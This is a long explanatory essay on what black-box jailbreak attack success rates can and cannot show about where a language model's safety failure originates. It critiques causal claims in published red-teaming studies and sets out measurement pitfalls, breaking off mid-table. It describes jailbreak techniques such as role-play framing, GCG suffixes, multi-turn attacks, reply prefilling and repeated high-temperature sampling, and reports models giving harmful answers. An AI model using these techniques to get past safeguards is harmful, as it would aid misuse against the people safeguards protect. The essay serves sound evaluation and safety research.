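# Inferring where a safety failure lives from black-box attack results

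## What a black-box attack measures and where a failure could come from

A large language model continues a text by computing which words are likely to come next, and a chat assistant is a language model set up to continue a conversation. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons, and researchers test how reliably they refuse by attacking them. A black-box attack uses only the model's inputs and outputs. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, a prompt or conversation designed to make a model answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, judged to have received a harmful answer. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), for instance, the tested systems gave unsafe responses to an average of 11.08% of plain requests and 18.65%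 of the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks.

Rates like these describe behaviour. Many readers also want to know whether the fault lies in the network's design, the text it learned from, or the way its developers taught it to refuse. That is hard to infer from the rate, because the network is only one of many components between the attacker's prompt and the final verdict, and it was itself shaped by a long development process.

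### One request, from prompt to verdict

A user might ask for a message that would trick people out of their bank passwords, and present the request as a scene for a play. On many commercial services, the text first meets an input filter, a smaller program that sorts prompts into acceptable and unacceptable. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes filters of this kind around its model Claude Fable 5. When a filter flags a request, the service blocks it and sends it to a less capable model. A filter can fail by missing the disguised request. It can also confuse the tester, because the answer may come from a different model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5.1, an older model answered roughly half of the coding runs in one test of that release, where attackers hid instructions in material the model had to process. The two models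 had nearly the same attack rate (0.06% and 0.07%), so mixing their answers did not distort the result, but the runs had to be separated to establish this.

If the request passes the filter, software adds a system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, and the chat template's markers, which show where each speaker's turn begins. A tokeniser then cuts everything into tokens, the word fragments on which the network operates. The added text affects how safely a model responds. Anthropic measured how often its models responded harmlessly to plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak and with the production filters switched off. Fable 5.1 did so 94.67% of the time with no system prompt and 99.53% on the consumer site, with the site's system prompt in place. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 96.34% and 98.54%. Opus 5 was therefore safer than Fable 5.1 without a system prompt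 but less safe with the site's prompt, even though neither model's weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) had changed.

The tokens then pass through the network itself, a stack of layers that computes a probability for every possible next token. The model refuses when training has made a refusal a likelier continuation than a helpful answer, not because a programmer wrote a separate rule for refusing. In the example, the theatrical framing might shift the probabilities just enough to make a helpful opening likelier than a refusal.

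Software then picks a token, appends it and runs the network again, until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely token. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared repeated runs of the same prompts under different random seeds. At temperature 1, between 12% and 24% of prompts flipped between refusal and compliance, depending on the model. Even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token, 5% to 12% flipped, partly because of tiny numerical differences in the hardware and partly because the judge was inconsistent. Some settings are harder to notice than temperature. Gray Swan, a company that attacks models for their developers, found that runs it had labelled "without thinking" had let the model reason before answering, because a default in Anthropic's interface had changed.

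An output filter may check the finished answer before the user gets it. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, write the whole path as

Filter(LLM(Filter(P)))

where P is the prompt. They argue that an attack should count as a success only if it gets past both filters and the judge then finds the delivered answer harmful. Earlier evaluations, they say, had attacked the bare model. The gap between the two measures can be very wide. One attack, in which a second language model writes and revises the prompts, had a success rate of 94% against Mistral-7B, a small model whose weights anyone can download. Only 9% of its attempts got past Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, at both ends.

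The last component is the judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. The judge is not part of the product, but its mistakes affect the measured rate. Low rates need to be interpreted as carefully as high ones. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* warns that a small rise under jailbreaks may reflect real robustness, the model's failure to understand the rewritten prompt, effects of the judge and the sampling, or refusals triggered by the prompt's resemblance to a jailbreak rather than by its harmful content.

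The serving layer is everything around the weights (system prompt, template, sampling settings, filters, interface). Developers stack safeguards there and in training so that the failure of one does less harm, a strategy the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. This stacking also makes a failure harder to locate. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents two products with the same underlying model but different safeguards. A tester who found different attack success rates for Fable and Mythos could infer nothing about the network from that difference, because both products use the same one.

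### How the network came to be

Developers first choose an architecture, including the number of layers, how information moves between positions in the text, and usually the tokeniser. A failure to refuse could come from any of these choices. Mistral-7B, for example, uses sliding-window attention, in which each layer connects a token only to a limited stretch of the text before it, so the harmful part of a long prompt might have too little influence on the first words of the answer. The tokeniser can also affect attack results. Siddiky (2026), in *Why Do Different Aligned LLMs Exhibit Different Internal Responses*, points out that an attack string tuned to one model's vocabulary may break into different pieces under another's and become less effective. The second model's low attack success rate would then reflect the vocabulary mismatch rather than any particular skill at refusing.

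The next stage is pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous corpus. The resulting base model has most of the finished model's knowledge and skill but little of its assistant-like behaviour. The corpus can contribute to a failure by supplying dangerous knowledge, or skills that the later safety training does not adequately cover. Zhao, Li and Sun (2025) describe the second problem as mismatched generalisation in *SoK*, a survey of causal studies of jailbreaks. For example, the base model may have learned to read encoded text or less common languages that safety training did not adequately cover, so the model answers harmful requests written in those forms.

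Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, generally in several steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses, some of them refusals. The examples may be too few or too similar, and they may teach the wrong lesson. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separated the statement of refusal from the reason for it, and found that the bare statement contributed significantly to over-refusal, the refusing of harmless requests, because models picked up shallow cues. A model that refuses in response to certain words would probably also miss harmful requests that avoid them, though the study's finding concerns harmless requests. The formatting of the examples may also contribute to a failure. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), a model with two billion parameters had an attack rate of 53%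 on one safety test after fine-tuning with the chat template and 29% after fine-tuning without it. On a second test, the rates were 13% with the template and 20% without it.

Preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of responses, one marked better and one worse. If the people or models who marked the pairs tended to reward helpfulness, or if no pair contained a disguised request, the model may learn to give in to the kind of pressure a jailbreak applies. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring program rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more frequent. A scorer that rewards finished tasks more reliably than justified refusals will push the model towards finishing tasks. Zhao and colleagues' survey calls the general problem "competing objectives". The goals of pretraining, instruction-following and safety conflict, and an attacker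 can exploit the conflict, for instance by demanding that the answer open cheerfully and agreeably.

### What it means to locate a failure

With so many stages in play, saying that a failure "lives" in one of them needs a definition that an experiment could settle. The useful one is counterfactual. A component is a location of the failure if changing that component, with the others held fixed, would change how often the failure occurs. Zhao and colleagues put the idea in the notation of Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose theory of causality they build on. The average causal effect of a factor x on an outcome y is

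ACE = E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)]

Here E stands for an average. If y is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, each term is an attack success rate. The "do" means that the experimenter set x to that value, rather than finding a model where x happened to have it. Zhao and colleagues apply the formula inside trained models by blanking out a token or switching off a neuron and checking whether the judge's verdict changes. The formula works equally well for training choices, provided somebody trains the model both ways.

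The definition is useful only if the replacement is specified. A filter that blocked every answer would bring any model's rate to zero, so if any change counted, every failure would be located in the filter. A claim worth testing includes both the replacement and the attacks, for example that replacing one corpus with another lowers the rate on these prompts from 30% to 12%. Changing the pretraining data also changes the weights, so "held fixed" can only apply to the rest of the recipe, which the experimenter has to run again on the new base model.

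A failure can have more than one location. For example, the developers of the model that answers harmful requests when they are encoded might have prevented the failure either by keeping encoded text out of the corpus or by putting encoded requests among the refusal examples. The corpus and the refusal examples are then both fully locations of the failure, and it makes no sense to divide the blame between them by percentage.

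People who ask for "the cause" of a failure also conflate three questions: which training choice produced it, which part of the network carries it out, and where it would be easiest to fix. An answer to one is often poor evidence about the others. In experiments on open-weight models (those whose trained weights are public), Zhao and colleagues found that safety behaviour depended mostly on layers 2 to 12 and on 1% to 2% of neurons. This finding bears on the second question, but it is compatible with almost any account of the training, since every training choice takes effect through weights somewhere in the network.

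Knowing which part is responsible for a behavior may not help with fixing it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examined methods that trace a stored fact to particular layers and methods that rewrite the fact by editing a layer. Once the researchers accounted for which layer they edited, the tracing results explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation in how well the edit worked. The study was about facts, and refusal could behave differently, but it is a good reason not to assume that the part responsible for a behavior is the best part to edit.

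The quickest fix for a safety failure isn't always a change to the training choice that caused it. Before the launch of Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping. The company partly solved the problem by adding language to the consumer site's system prompt, which is faster than retraining. That doesn't mean the tendency came from a missing sentence in the prompt.

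### Two models, twenty points apart

A difference in attack success rates between two models shows little about its cause. In a hypothetical example, researchers send the same 200 jailbreaks to models A and B. Model A gives a harmful answer to 60 of them (30%) and model B to 20 (10%). The models have different architectures. A's developers pretrained it on an unfiltered web crawl, while B's removed pages about crime. A's post-training consisted only of supervised fine-tuning, while B's also included preference optimisation with many refusals. The researchers also accessed A through a bare API but B through a website with a system prompt instructing it to be cautious.

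The table lists five cases and, for each, the rate A would have with a single component from B and no other changes.

| What is really going on | B's system prompt | B's post-training | B's pretraining data | B's architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system prompt accounts for the whole gap | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| The extra refusal training accounts for it | 30% | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| The architecture accounts for it | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
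| The extra failures need both dangerous knowledge and thin refusal training | 30% | 10% | 10% | 30% |
| System prompt and refusal training account for half each | 20% | 20% | 30% | 30% |

Every row fits the measured 30% and 10% perfectly. The researchers could send 20,000 jailbreaks instead of 200 and measure both rates to within a fraction of a percentage point, but that wouldn't help them choose a row, because the rows differ only in their numbers for models that nobody has built or tested.

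Statisticians call this problem confounding. Here, a confounder is another difference between the compared models that could explain their different attack rates. Similarly, a hospital with a high death rate may have bad surgeons or may take in sicker patients, and counting the deaths more carefully would not show which. Confounding can also hide a real effect. If B had a weaker architecture but better post-training, the two might cancel out, and the equal attack rates would make the models look the same.

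The possible causes of a failure are especially hard to separate in language models because they tend to occur together. A company that worries about misuse will probably filter its corpus, spend longer training refusals and write a strict system prompt, so comparing more companies does not automatically separate the effects of these measures. Outsiders often cannot even list the differences between companies. For example, Anthropic describes the training data of Fable 5.1 as a proprietary mix of public web material, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, and describes its post-training in a single sentence.

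But comparing two well-chosen models can sometimes rule out one or two possible causes. In Xin and colleagues' tests, the attack that succeeded 94% of the time against Mistral-7B succeeded only 25% of the time against Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. Those models differ in architecture, pretraining and post-training, so the gap could come from any of them. Siddiky suggests also looking at Vicuna, which other developers made by fine-tuning Llama 2 on conversations with a chatbot. Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat both descend from Llama 2, so they share an architecture and pretraining data, and neither of these alone can explain a difference in how the two models respond to the same jailbreak. The difference has to come from what happened after pretraining, or from how the models were served and judged. A different architecture might still have made both models safer, but this comparison can't show that.

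## How published reports move from attack rates to causes

In the example of models A and B, five explanations fitted the same two attack rates. Researchers who publish real attack rates face the same problem with more models, and they often pick one explanation anyway. In the three reports discussed below, from 2025 and 2026, researchers found real differences between models and then attributed them to causes they had not tested.

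### DeepSeek R1 and its training methods

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost far less to train. Within weeks, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had attacked it. They drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful behaviours, and ran an algorithm that searched for a jailbreak for each one. They set the temperature to 0, and people helped to verify the successes. A request counted against a model if the algorithm found a jailbreak that worked, and R1 failed on all 50. The 50 were harmful requests, not common jailbreak prompts as Fortune (2025) reported.

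Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods, which included distillation, reinforcement learning and having the model check its own chain of thought, might have weakened R1's safeguards. Distillation is the easiest to rule out. Cisco's post defines it as using a large model to train smaller ones, and the full R1, with 671 billion parameters, is the large model, so making smaller models from it could not have changed it.

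Results for the other models tested cast doubt on the other two methods as causes. According to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*, the researchers also attacked Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tangermann's *DeepSeek Failed Every Single Security Test, Researchers Found* reports that Llama failed 96% of the time and o1-preview 26%. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes post-training by supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reinforcement learning. Meta did try reinforcement learning, according to the review *LLMs4All* (2025), but found that DPO needed less computing and worked better. So Llama, with neither reinforcement learning nor R1's long chains of thought, failed almost as often as R1, while o1-preview, a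 reasoning model, had the lowest failure rate of the six.

Fifty requests are too few to separate R1 from Llama at all. Of the 100 requests put to the two models, 98 produced a successful attack and two did not. If the models were equally vulnerable and the two failed attacks fell at random, the chance of both falling to Llama would be

C(50,2) / C(100,2) = 1,225 / 4,950 ≈ 0.25

where C(n,2) is the number of ways to pick two requests out of n. The chance of both falling to the same model, whichever one it was, is twice that, or about 0.5. This is the p-value of Fisher's exact test, and it means that equally vulnerable models would produce a gap this large about half the time. (If both models faced the same 50 requests, a paired test is more appropriate, and it also gives 0.5.) Nor does a perfect score establish that the true rate is 100%. The lowest rate p that would still produce 50 successes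 out of 50 with a probability of 2.5% satisfies p⁵⁰ = 0.025, so p is about 0.93. The 95% interval for R1 therefore starts near 93%, and Llama's runs from about 86% to just over 99%.

Llama's result shows that a model can fail nearly every time without R1's training methods. Those methods may still have caused R1's failures, since two models can fail for different reasons.

Chance cannot explain the gap between R1 and o1-preview, but filters might. Cisco's post credits o1's resistance to its "model guardrails", which could mean its training or something in the serving layer. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compared R1 with a later OpenAI model and suggested that OpenAI's mechanism for detecting policy violations had probably done much to protect o3-mini. DeepSeek measured the effect of its own filter in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its risk-control system compares each user's message with a list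 of keywords and sends any match to another DeepSeek model, which reviews the conversation. Under jailbreaks, R1 gave unsafe responses 85.9% of the time without this system and 4.3% with it. That drop of 81.6 points is larger than the 74-point gap between R1 and o1-preview in Cisco's test. The strength of the attack mattered too. In *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (2025), Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, from the same team as Cisco's post, got o1-preview's rate up to 56%, with Llama at 96%. Their paper repeats the explanation about cheap training, but they ran no other attack methods on DeepSeek for comparison.

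The best evidence for Cisco's reading is a comparison Cisco did not make, between R1 and V3, an ordinary chat model that DeepSeek built from the same base model. DeepSeek tested both models by combining 2,232 jailbreak templates with its own safety questions. Without the risk-control system, R1 gave unsafe responses 85.9% of the time and V3 36.4%. The two models share an architecture and pretraining data, so neither can explain the gap. Something in R1's post-training probably made it easier to attack, although part of the gap may come from judging R1's visible reasoning along with its answer.

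But R1's post-training differed from V3's in several ways at once. Reasoning training may have eroded refusals that the model would otherwise have learned, or DeepSeek may have done too little safety training. DeepSeek did train a safety scorer on 106,000 labelled prompts, but it used scorers of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) supports both explanations. It reports signs that R1 was much less safe than V3 and presents them as raising questions about reasoning training, but it also describes R1's failures as unsurprising in a model without extensive safety training. Cisco's explanations differed too. DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice president, told WIRED, in remarks quoted in TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking*, that the investment had perhaps not gone into safety,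 which would mean that reinforcement learning was not at fault.

*FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) found that an updated version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, was harder to attack than an updated version of its ordinary model, V3. On 96 jailbreak prompts, attacks succeeded 39.6% of the time against R1 and 66.7% against V3. This counts against any general rule that reasoning training makes models less safe. It doesn't refute Cisco's claim about the first R1, because DeepSeek may have improved its safety training in the meantime. Later results support Cisco's finding about behaviour better than its explanation. Pelrine, in *Security Stress Test*, reported success rates of 98% to 100% against the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

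### Eight models and their makers' priorities

Later in 2025, another Cisco team (Chang, Conley and colleagues, *Death by a Thousand Prompts*) tested eight open-weight models, each from a different developer. The team sent every model 1,024 single prompts and also ran multi-turn attacks, in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, adapted its requests over a conversation of typically five to ten turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged the responses. The last column of the table shows what the team took from each developer's own documents.

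| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Developer's documents, as Chang and colleagues read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | 21.97% | 92.78% | Model has no moderation mechanisms |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | 16.70% | 87.02% | Leaves developers to tailor safety to their use |
| Alibaba Qwen3-32B | 12.70% | 86.18% | No acknowledgement of safety |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.07% | 79.65% | No acknowledgement of safety |
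| Microsoft Phi-4 | 6.35% | 54.20% | Took steps against malicious fine-tuning |
| Zhipu GLM-4.5-Air | 7.42% | 48.36% | Tested for safety, with room for improvement |
| OpenAI GPT-OSS-20b | 6.35% | 39.66% | Took steps against malicious fine-tuning |
| Google Gemma 3 1B | 15.33% | 25.86% | Rigorous safety protocols |

The team concluded from this that "alignment strategies and lab priorities significantly influence resilience". They described Llama and Qwen as focused on capability and Gemma as designed for safety.

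The gap between Gemma's and Llama's multi-turn attack rates may reflect model size rather than Google's priorities. Llama's multi-turn rate is more than three times Gemma's, although their single-turn rates differ by only 14 prompts out of 1,024, but Llama also has 70 times as many parameters. To fail a multi-turn attack, a model has to follow the conversation, remember details from earlier turns and combine them into an answer that achieves the attacker's aim. A model with one billion parameters may lose track of the conversation and write something too muddled to count as a successful attack, and its attack rate would then be low because it lacks the ability. Single prompts demand less of this skill, and on those Gemma ranked only fifth of the eight models, which is odd for the model that supposedly had the strongest safety training.

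Capability could also work in the opposite direction, since a stronger model may be better at noticing where a conversation is heading. Researchers therefore can't correct for capability by assuming small models look safer than they are. They could give Gemma harmless tasks with the same conversational structure and see whether it completes them, or test a large Gemma beside a small Llama. Chang and colleagues left comparisons between models of different sizes within a family to future work.

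The evidence about priorities comes almost entirely from the developers' documents, which record what a company chose to publish and are easy to read selectively. Chang and colleagues put Meta among the labs that leave safety to others, but they also list it, with Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, among the developers that reported taking steps against malicious fine-tuning. If Llama's rate had been 30%, the second passage would have explained it well. Sorting the labs from their documents before running any attacks would have been a much better test. The report also interprets clusters in a plot of the two attack rates as "indicating shared architectural flaws", though its design does not separate architecture from other possible causes.

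In the team's defence, the documents match the rates fairly well. The three developers whose technical reports, by the team's account, did not acknowledge safety all had multi-turn rates of about 80% or more, while three of the four that reported precautions were below 55%. Mistral's statement about moderation is also direct evidence of a missing safeguard. Some of these companies plausibly did little to train their models for long adversarial conversations, but the rates can't show how much of the gap this explains, or whether it explains any of the gap between Gemma and Llama.

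Two of the team's members, Conley and Chang, were more careful in their later paper, *Proprietary Problems* (2026). They tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, and called their approach "intentionally comparative rather than causal". Their results also give reason to doubt that a lab's priorities alone explain attack rates. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a multi-turn attack rate of 24.68%, about twice the rates of its smaller versions, GPT-5.4 Mini (12.18%) and GPT-5.4 Nano (12.61%). A company's general attitude to safety is a poor explanation for differences between its own models. Size is one possible explanation, but OpenAI may also have trained the three differently. For xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, a change in the reasoning setting alone went with a 45-point difference.

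### Thirteen families and their investment in safety

The largest of the three studies comes from Huawei. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters. They used five sets of harmful requests and 56 jailbreak techniques, and added attacks that imitate the beginning of a model's reasoning, placed at the end of the user's prompt or at the start of the model's reply. They called the models 4.6 million times in total. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Google's Gemma 3 were the safest families. ByteDance's Seed-OSS, the older Mistral models and the small models distilled from DeepSeek R1 were the most vulnerable.

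Li and colleagues write that these gaps can be read as "indicators of varying institutional investments in safety research" and of the maturity of each developer's training process. They are much more cautious about architecture. The three safest models in their study share a design called mixture of experts, but they don't attribute the models' safety to it, because the models' safety data, training methods and alignment efforts are "not directly comparable".

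That caution is correct, and it also applies to Li and colleagues' claim about investment, because differences in architecture could produce an apparent effect of training. The model families were also released at different times, from September 2023 to December 2025. Developers of the newer models may have trained them on jailbreaks that were already public, which would lower attack rates without any large investment. Li and colleagues had no direct measure of investment, such as budgets, staff or the number of safety examples, so they inferred it from the attack rates it was supposed to explain.

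The paper's summary also ranks the causes, placing reasoning ability, training data and training methods above size and architecture. This is hard to reconcile with the later finding that the effect of the mixture-of-experts architecture "still remains unclear", because an effect of unknown size can't be ranked.

The scoring also affects which developers look careless. For each set of requests, Li and colleagues took the highest rate that any of their added attacks achieved, then averaged these maxima over the five sets. Models that can either answer directly or reason first faced the attacks in both modes, so they had more chances to record a high maximum. GPT-OSS still ranked safest, but the second mode may have hurt Seed-OSS. Using the worst case matters even more, because Seed-OSS's attack rate rose from 0.6% to 96.5% in one comparison when the attackers could write the opening words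 of its reply. A developer could therefore have invested heavily in refusals to ordinary prompts and still ranked near the bottom. Another complication is that the judge, Qwen3Guard, belongs to the same Qwen series as one of the top-ranked families.

Model size had no consistent effect on vulnerability. Larger models were more vulnerable within the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and R1-distilled families but safer within Gemma, so a single correction for size would make some comparisons worse. The Gemma result also gives some support to Chang and colleagues. If Gemma 3 1B had resisted attacks only because it was small, the larger Gemma models should have done badly, but the 27-billion-parameter version was among the five safest of the 32 models. The support is limited because Li and colleagues did not use multi-turn attacks.

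Their own reading also has a good argument behind it. Alibaba made two versions of Qwen3-Next from the same base model, one for following instructions and one for reasoning, and their safety differed considerably. Post-training can evidently produce large gaps even when architecture and pretraining are the same, so it is a plausible source of the gaps between families. "Investment" could be a loose name for better post-training. But a company can spend a lot on safety training that doesn't work, or get good refusals for little money, and a developer trying to fix a model needs to know which data or method to change.

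### Errors common to the three reports

All three teams counted prompts, but the strength of their explanations depended on the number of models or developers. More prompts make each model's rate more precise, but testing a claim about how developers' choices affect safety requires many developers who chose differently. Cisco's first test had six models and its second had eight. Huawei's 4.6 million calls went to models from only nine developers. With eight models, an equation with a constant and seven model traits will generally reproduce all eight attack rates exactly, even if the traits are irrelevant, such as the length of the company's name. Real models differ in far more than seven ways, so a good fit between the rates and an explanation about the labs is weak evidence for that explanation.

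The teams also chose causes that they had not measured separately. Nobody varied the amount of reinforcement learning in R1, scored the labs' priorities in advance, or counted what the developers had spent. Each team chose whatever seemed most distinctive about the models that did badly. For R1, that was its cheap and novel training, which had been in the news all week. The teams could have checked, without new experiments, whether their proposed causes predicted the awkward cases already in the data, such as Llama's 96% and Gemma's middling single-turn rate.

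Each document states its causal claims more strongly in some places than in others. Cisco wrote in its summary that the training methods "may have compromised" safety, but in its results section that the low budget "comes at a different cost: safety and security". Chang and colleagues wrote both that alignment strategies "may factor into" resilience and that they "significantly influence" it. Li and colleagues began with what the gaps "can be interpreted as" and went on to state which causes "matter more". The stronger wording has no extra evidence behind it, but it is easily repeated. Tangermann, for example, quoted Cisco's line about the cost to safety and left out the sentence with "may" in it.

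## Checking that two attack success rates can be compared

Two attack success rates can differ even when the models behave identically. One team may have allowed the attacker more attempts, used a more lenient judge, or reached the model through an interface with an extra filter. Each of these differences can produce a gap of 40 percentage points or more, as large as the gaps researchers attribute to training or architecture, so they should be ruled out first.

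### What an attack success rate estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain the problem with an analogy to clinical trials. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survived for three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors who call the new drug better are using these percentages to estimate how future patients would do. If the 65% were instead a two-year survival rate, the comparison would be invalid, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates are often invalid because the two rates similarly measure different things.

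An attack success rate is also an estimate. The quantity behind it, which statisticians call the estimand, is the probability that a harmful request of a certain kind gets a harmful answer under certain conditions. To define it, researchers need a threat model with three parts: a criterion s for what counts as a harmful answer, a population D of requests, and the conditions C, which include what the attacker can see, change and spend. In the simplest case, with one attempt per request, the estimand is

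α = P[s(L(P); P) = 1], with P drawn from D

where L(P) is the model's response to request P, and s is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Researchers never observe s directly. They have a judge, which applies the criterion with some mistakes, and a list of requests, which stands in for the population.

Two rates can be meaningfully compared if they meet two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the estimands would be worth comparing even if researchers knew both exactly. The second, measurement validity, is that each measured rate accurately estimates its estimand.

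xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) contains two rates that look comparable and probably aren't. In its reasoning mode, Grok 4.1 answered 7% of plain harmful requests but only 2% when the testers added a jailbreak. It would be strange if jailbreaks made the model safer. The likelier explanation is in xAI's description of the jailbreak test, which measures whether a jailbreak gets the model to answer requests it "previously would have refused". The 2% therefore seems to leave out the requests that the model answers anyway. The card also corrects an old mistake. xAI's refusal test has prompts in six languages, but the company had run only the English ones for its earlier model cards. Anyone who compared the old and new cards could mistake the effect of five more languages for a change in the model.

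Attack conditions can differ between models even within one experiment. If researchers tune jailbreaks on model A and then test them on both A and B, only A is tested with attacks tailored to it. A lower success rate on B would show that the attacks transfer poorly, but not that B is harder to attack.

Anyone comparing two rates also needs to read the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the 160 "harmful" requests in an earlier comparison of jailbreaks by Junjie Chu and colleagues included a question about how adult content creators manage their online presence. They also checked the ten requests on political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. For one request, an answer would clearly have broken the policy; seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Without any jailbreak, the attack success rate on the 160 requests was 31%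 for Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% for Vicuna 7B. Some of Vicuna's extra 21 points may just reflect less over-refusal of requests like these, even though both models descend from Llama 2 and so seem well suited to a comparison of post-training.

### Counting attempts

A published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat shows how much the counting rule matters. GCG uses the model's internals to search for a string that makes the model comply when added to a request. Generation Exploitation leaves the request alone and varies the sampling settings. The researchers who introduced Generation Exploitation reported success rates of 31% for GCG and 89% for their own method, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

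Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the two attacks had very different numbers of chances. After 500 steps of searching, GCG got a single answer per request. Generation Exploitation got eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. If a request has a probability p of succeeding on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

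1 − (1 − p)^K

For p = 0.01 and K = 392, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98, so a request that fails 99 times out of 100 would almost certainly count as a success. A fairer test would also have sampled 392 answers for GCG, each using a different string from its search.

The number of attempts can also reverse the order of two models. Here are two hypothetical ones, each tested on 100 requests.

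| Behaviour of the model | Rate with one attempt | Rate with the best of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 10 of the requests and never the other 90 | 10% | 10% |
| Answers each of the 100 requests 2% of the time | 2% | 64% |

The second model is safer against an attacker who asks once, but much less safe against one who keeps asking. Both columns are correct, and the relevant one depends on which attacker the threat model assumes. Plotting the attack success rate against the number of attempts would show both results.

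Chouldechova and colleagues found a pattern like the second row when they repeated the Generation Exploitation experiment, taking 49 answers to each of 100 requests at every setting. For Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but they also raised others from practically no chance to a small one, which becomes large over 49 attempts. So most of the apparent effect of the sampling settings came from combining them with many attempts. Temperature alone had some effect on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, whose one-attempt rate rose more clearly.

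The team then tested repetition alone as an attack by sending Llama 2 7B Chat each of the 160 plain requests 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks that Chu and colleagues had compared scored 88% on this model, though with a different judge. Many of the 160 requests were hardly harmful, and a temperature of 2.0 is unusually high, so the 83% overstates how often repetition gets dangerous help.

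Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a tougher version of this test. They took 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful instructions, and used a temperature of 0.8, their software's default. Llama 2 7B Chat gave no harmful answers when they made each request once. When they made each request 100 times, half of the requests got at least one answer that their strictest judge counted as harmful, though they estimated the share at about 42% in an informal check by hand. Repetition therefore works on clearly harmful requests at an ordinary temperature too. A study that allows a jailbreak 50 attempts should also report the success rate of 50 attempts at the plain request on each model. Otherwise a reader can't tell how much of the jailbreak's success rate comes from the jailbreak itself.

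Giving two attacks the same number of answers may not be enough to make their success rates comparable. Nguyen and colleagues first compared two attacks on Vicuna under their usual settings. DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of science fiction, had one attempt and succeeded on 32% of requests. A rewriting attack, which ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, succeeded on 64%. They then gave DeepInception five attempts and limited the rewriting attack to one search of up to five rounds. DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. Both attacks now had at most five candidate answers, but the rewriting attack had also lost four of its five starting points, so the experiment can't show whether having fewer answers or fewer starting points lowered its success rate more.

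Two papers can use the same name for different counting rules. Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use "Top-1" for the share of requests that at least one prompt template breaks, while others use it for the success rate of the single best template. If each of ten templates breaks a different tenth of the requests, the first rate is 100% and the second is 10%.

The unit of counting also affects how precise a rate is. Conley and Chang made about 466 multi-turn attacks per model, but these came from only about 97 conversations. Attacks within a conversation are likely to succeed or fail together, so the effective sample is smaller than 466. Conley and Chang calculated their margins of error as if every attack were an independent trial, so the margins are probably too narrow.

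### Errors by the judge

Suppose a fraction a of a model's responses are truly harmful. The judge flags some share of those, its true positive rate (TPR), and also wrongly flags some share of the harmless ones, its false positive rate (FPR). Out of N responses, it flags TPR × aN harmful ones and FPR × (1 − a)N harmless ones. Dividing by N gives the attack success rate that researchers should expect to measure:

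expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

If the judge's error rates differ between two models, their measured rates will generally differ even when a is the same. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both give harmful answers half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. The expected rates are nevertheless 0.46 for the first system and 0.60 for the second. The formula and the 80% accuracy together determine the error rates behind these figures:

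| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
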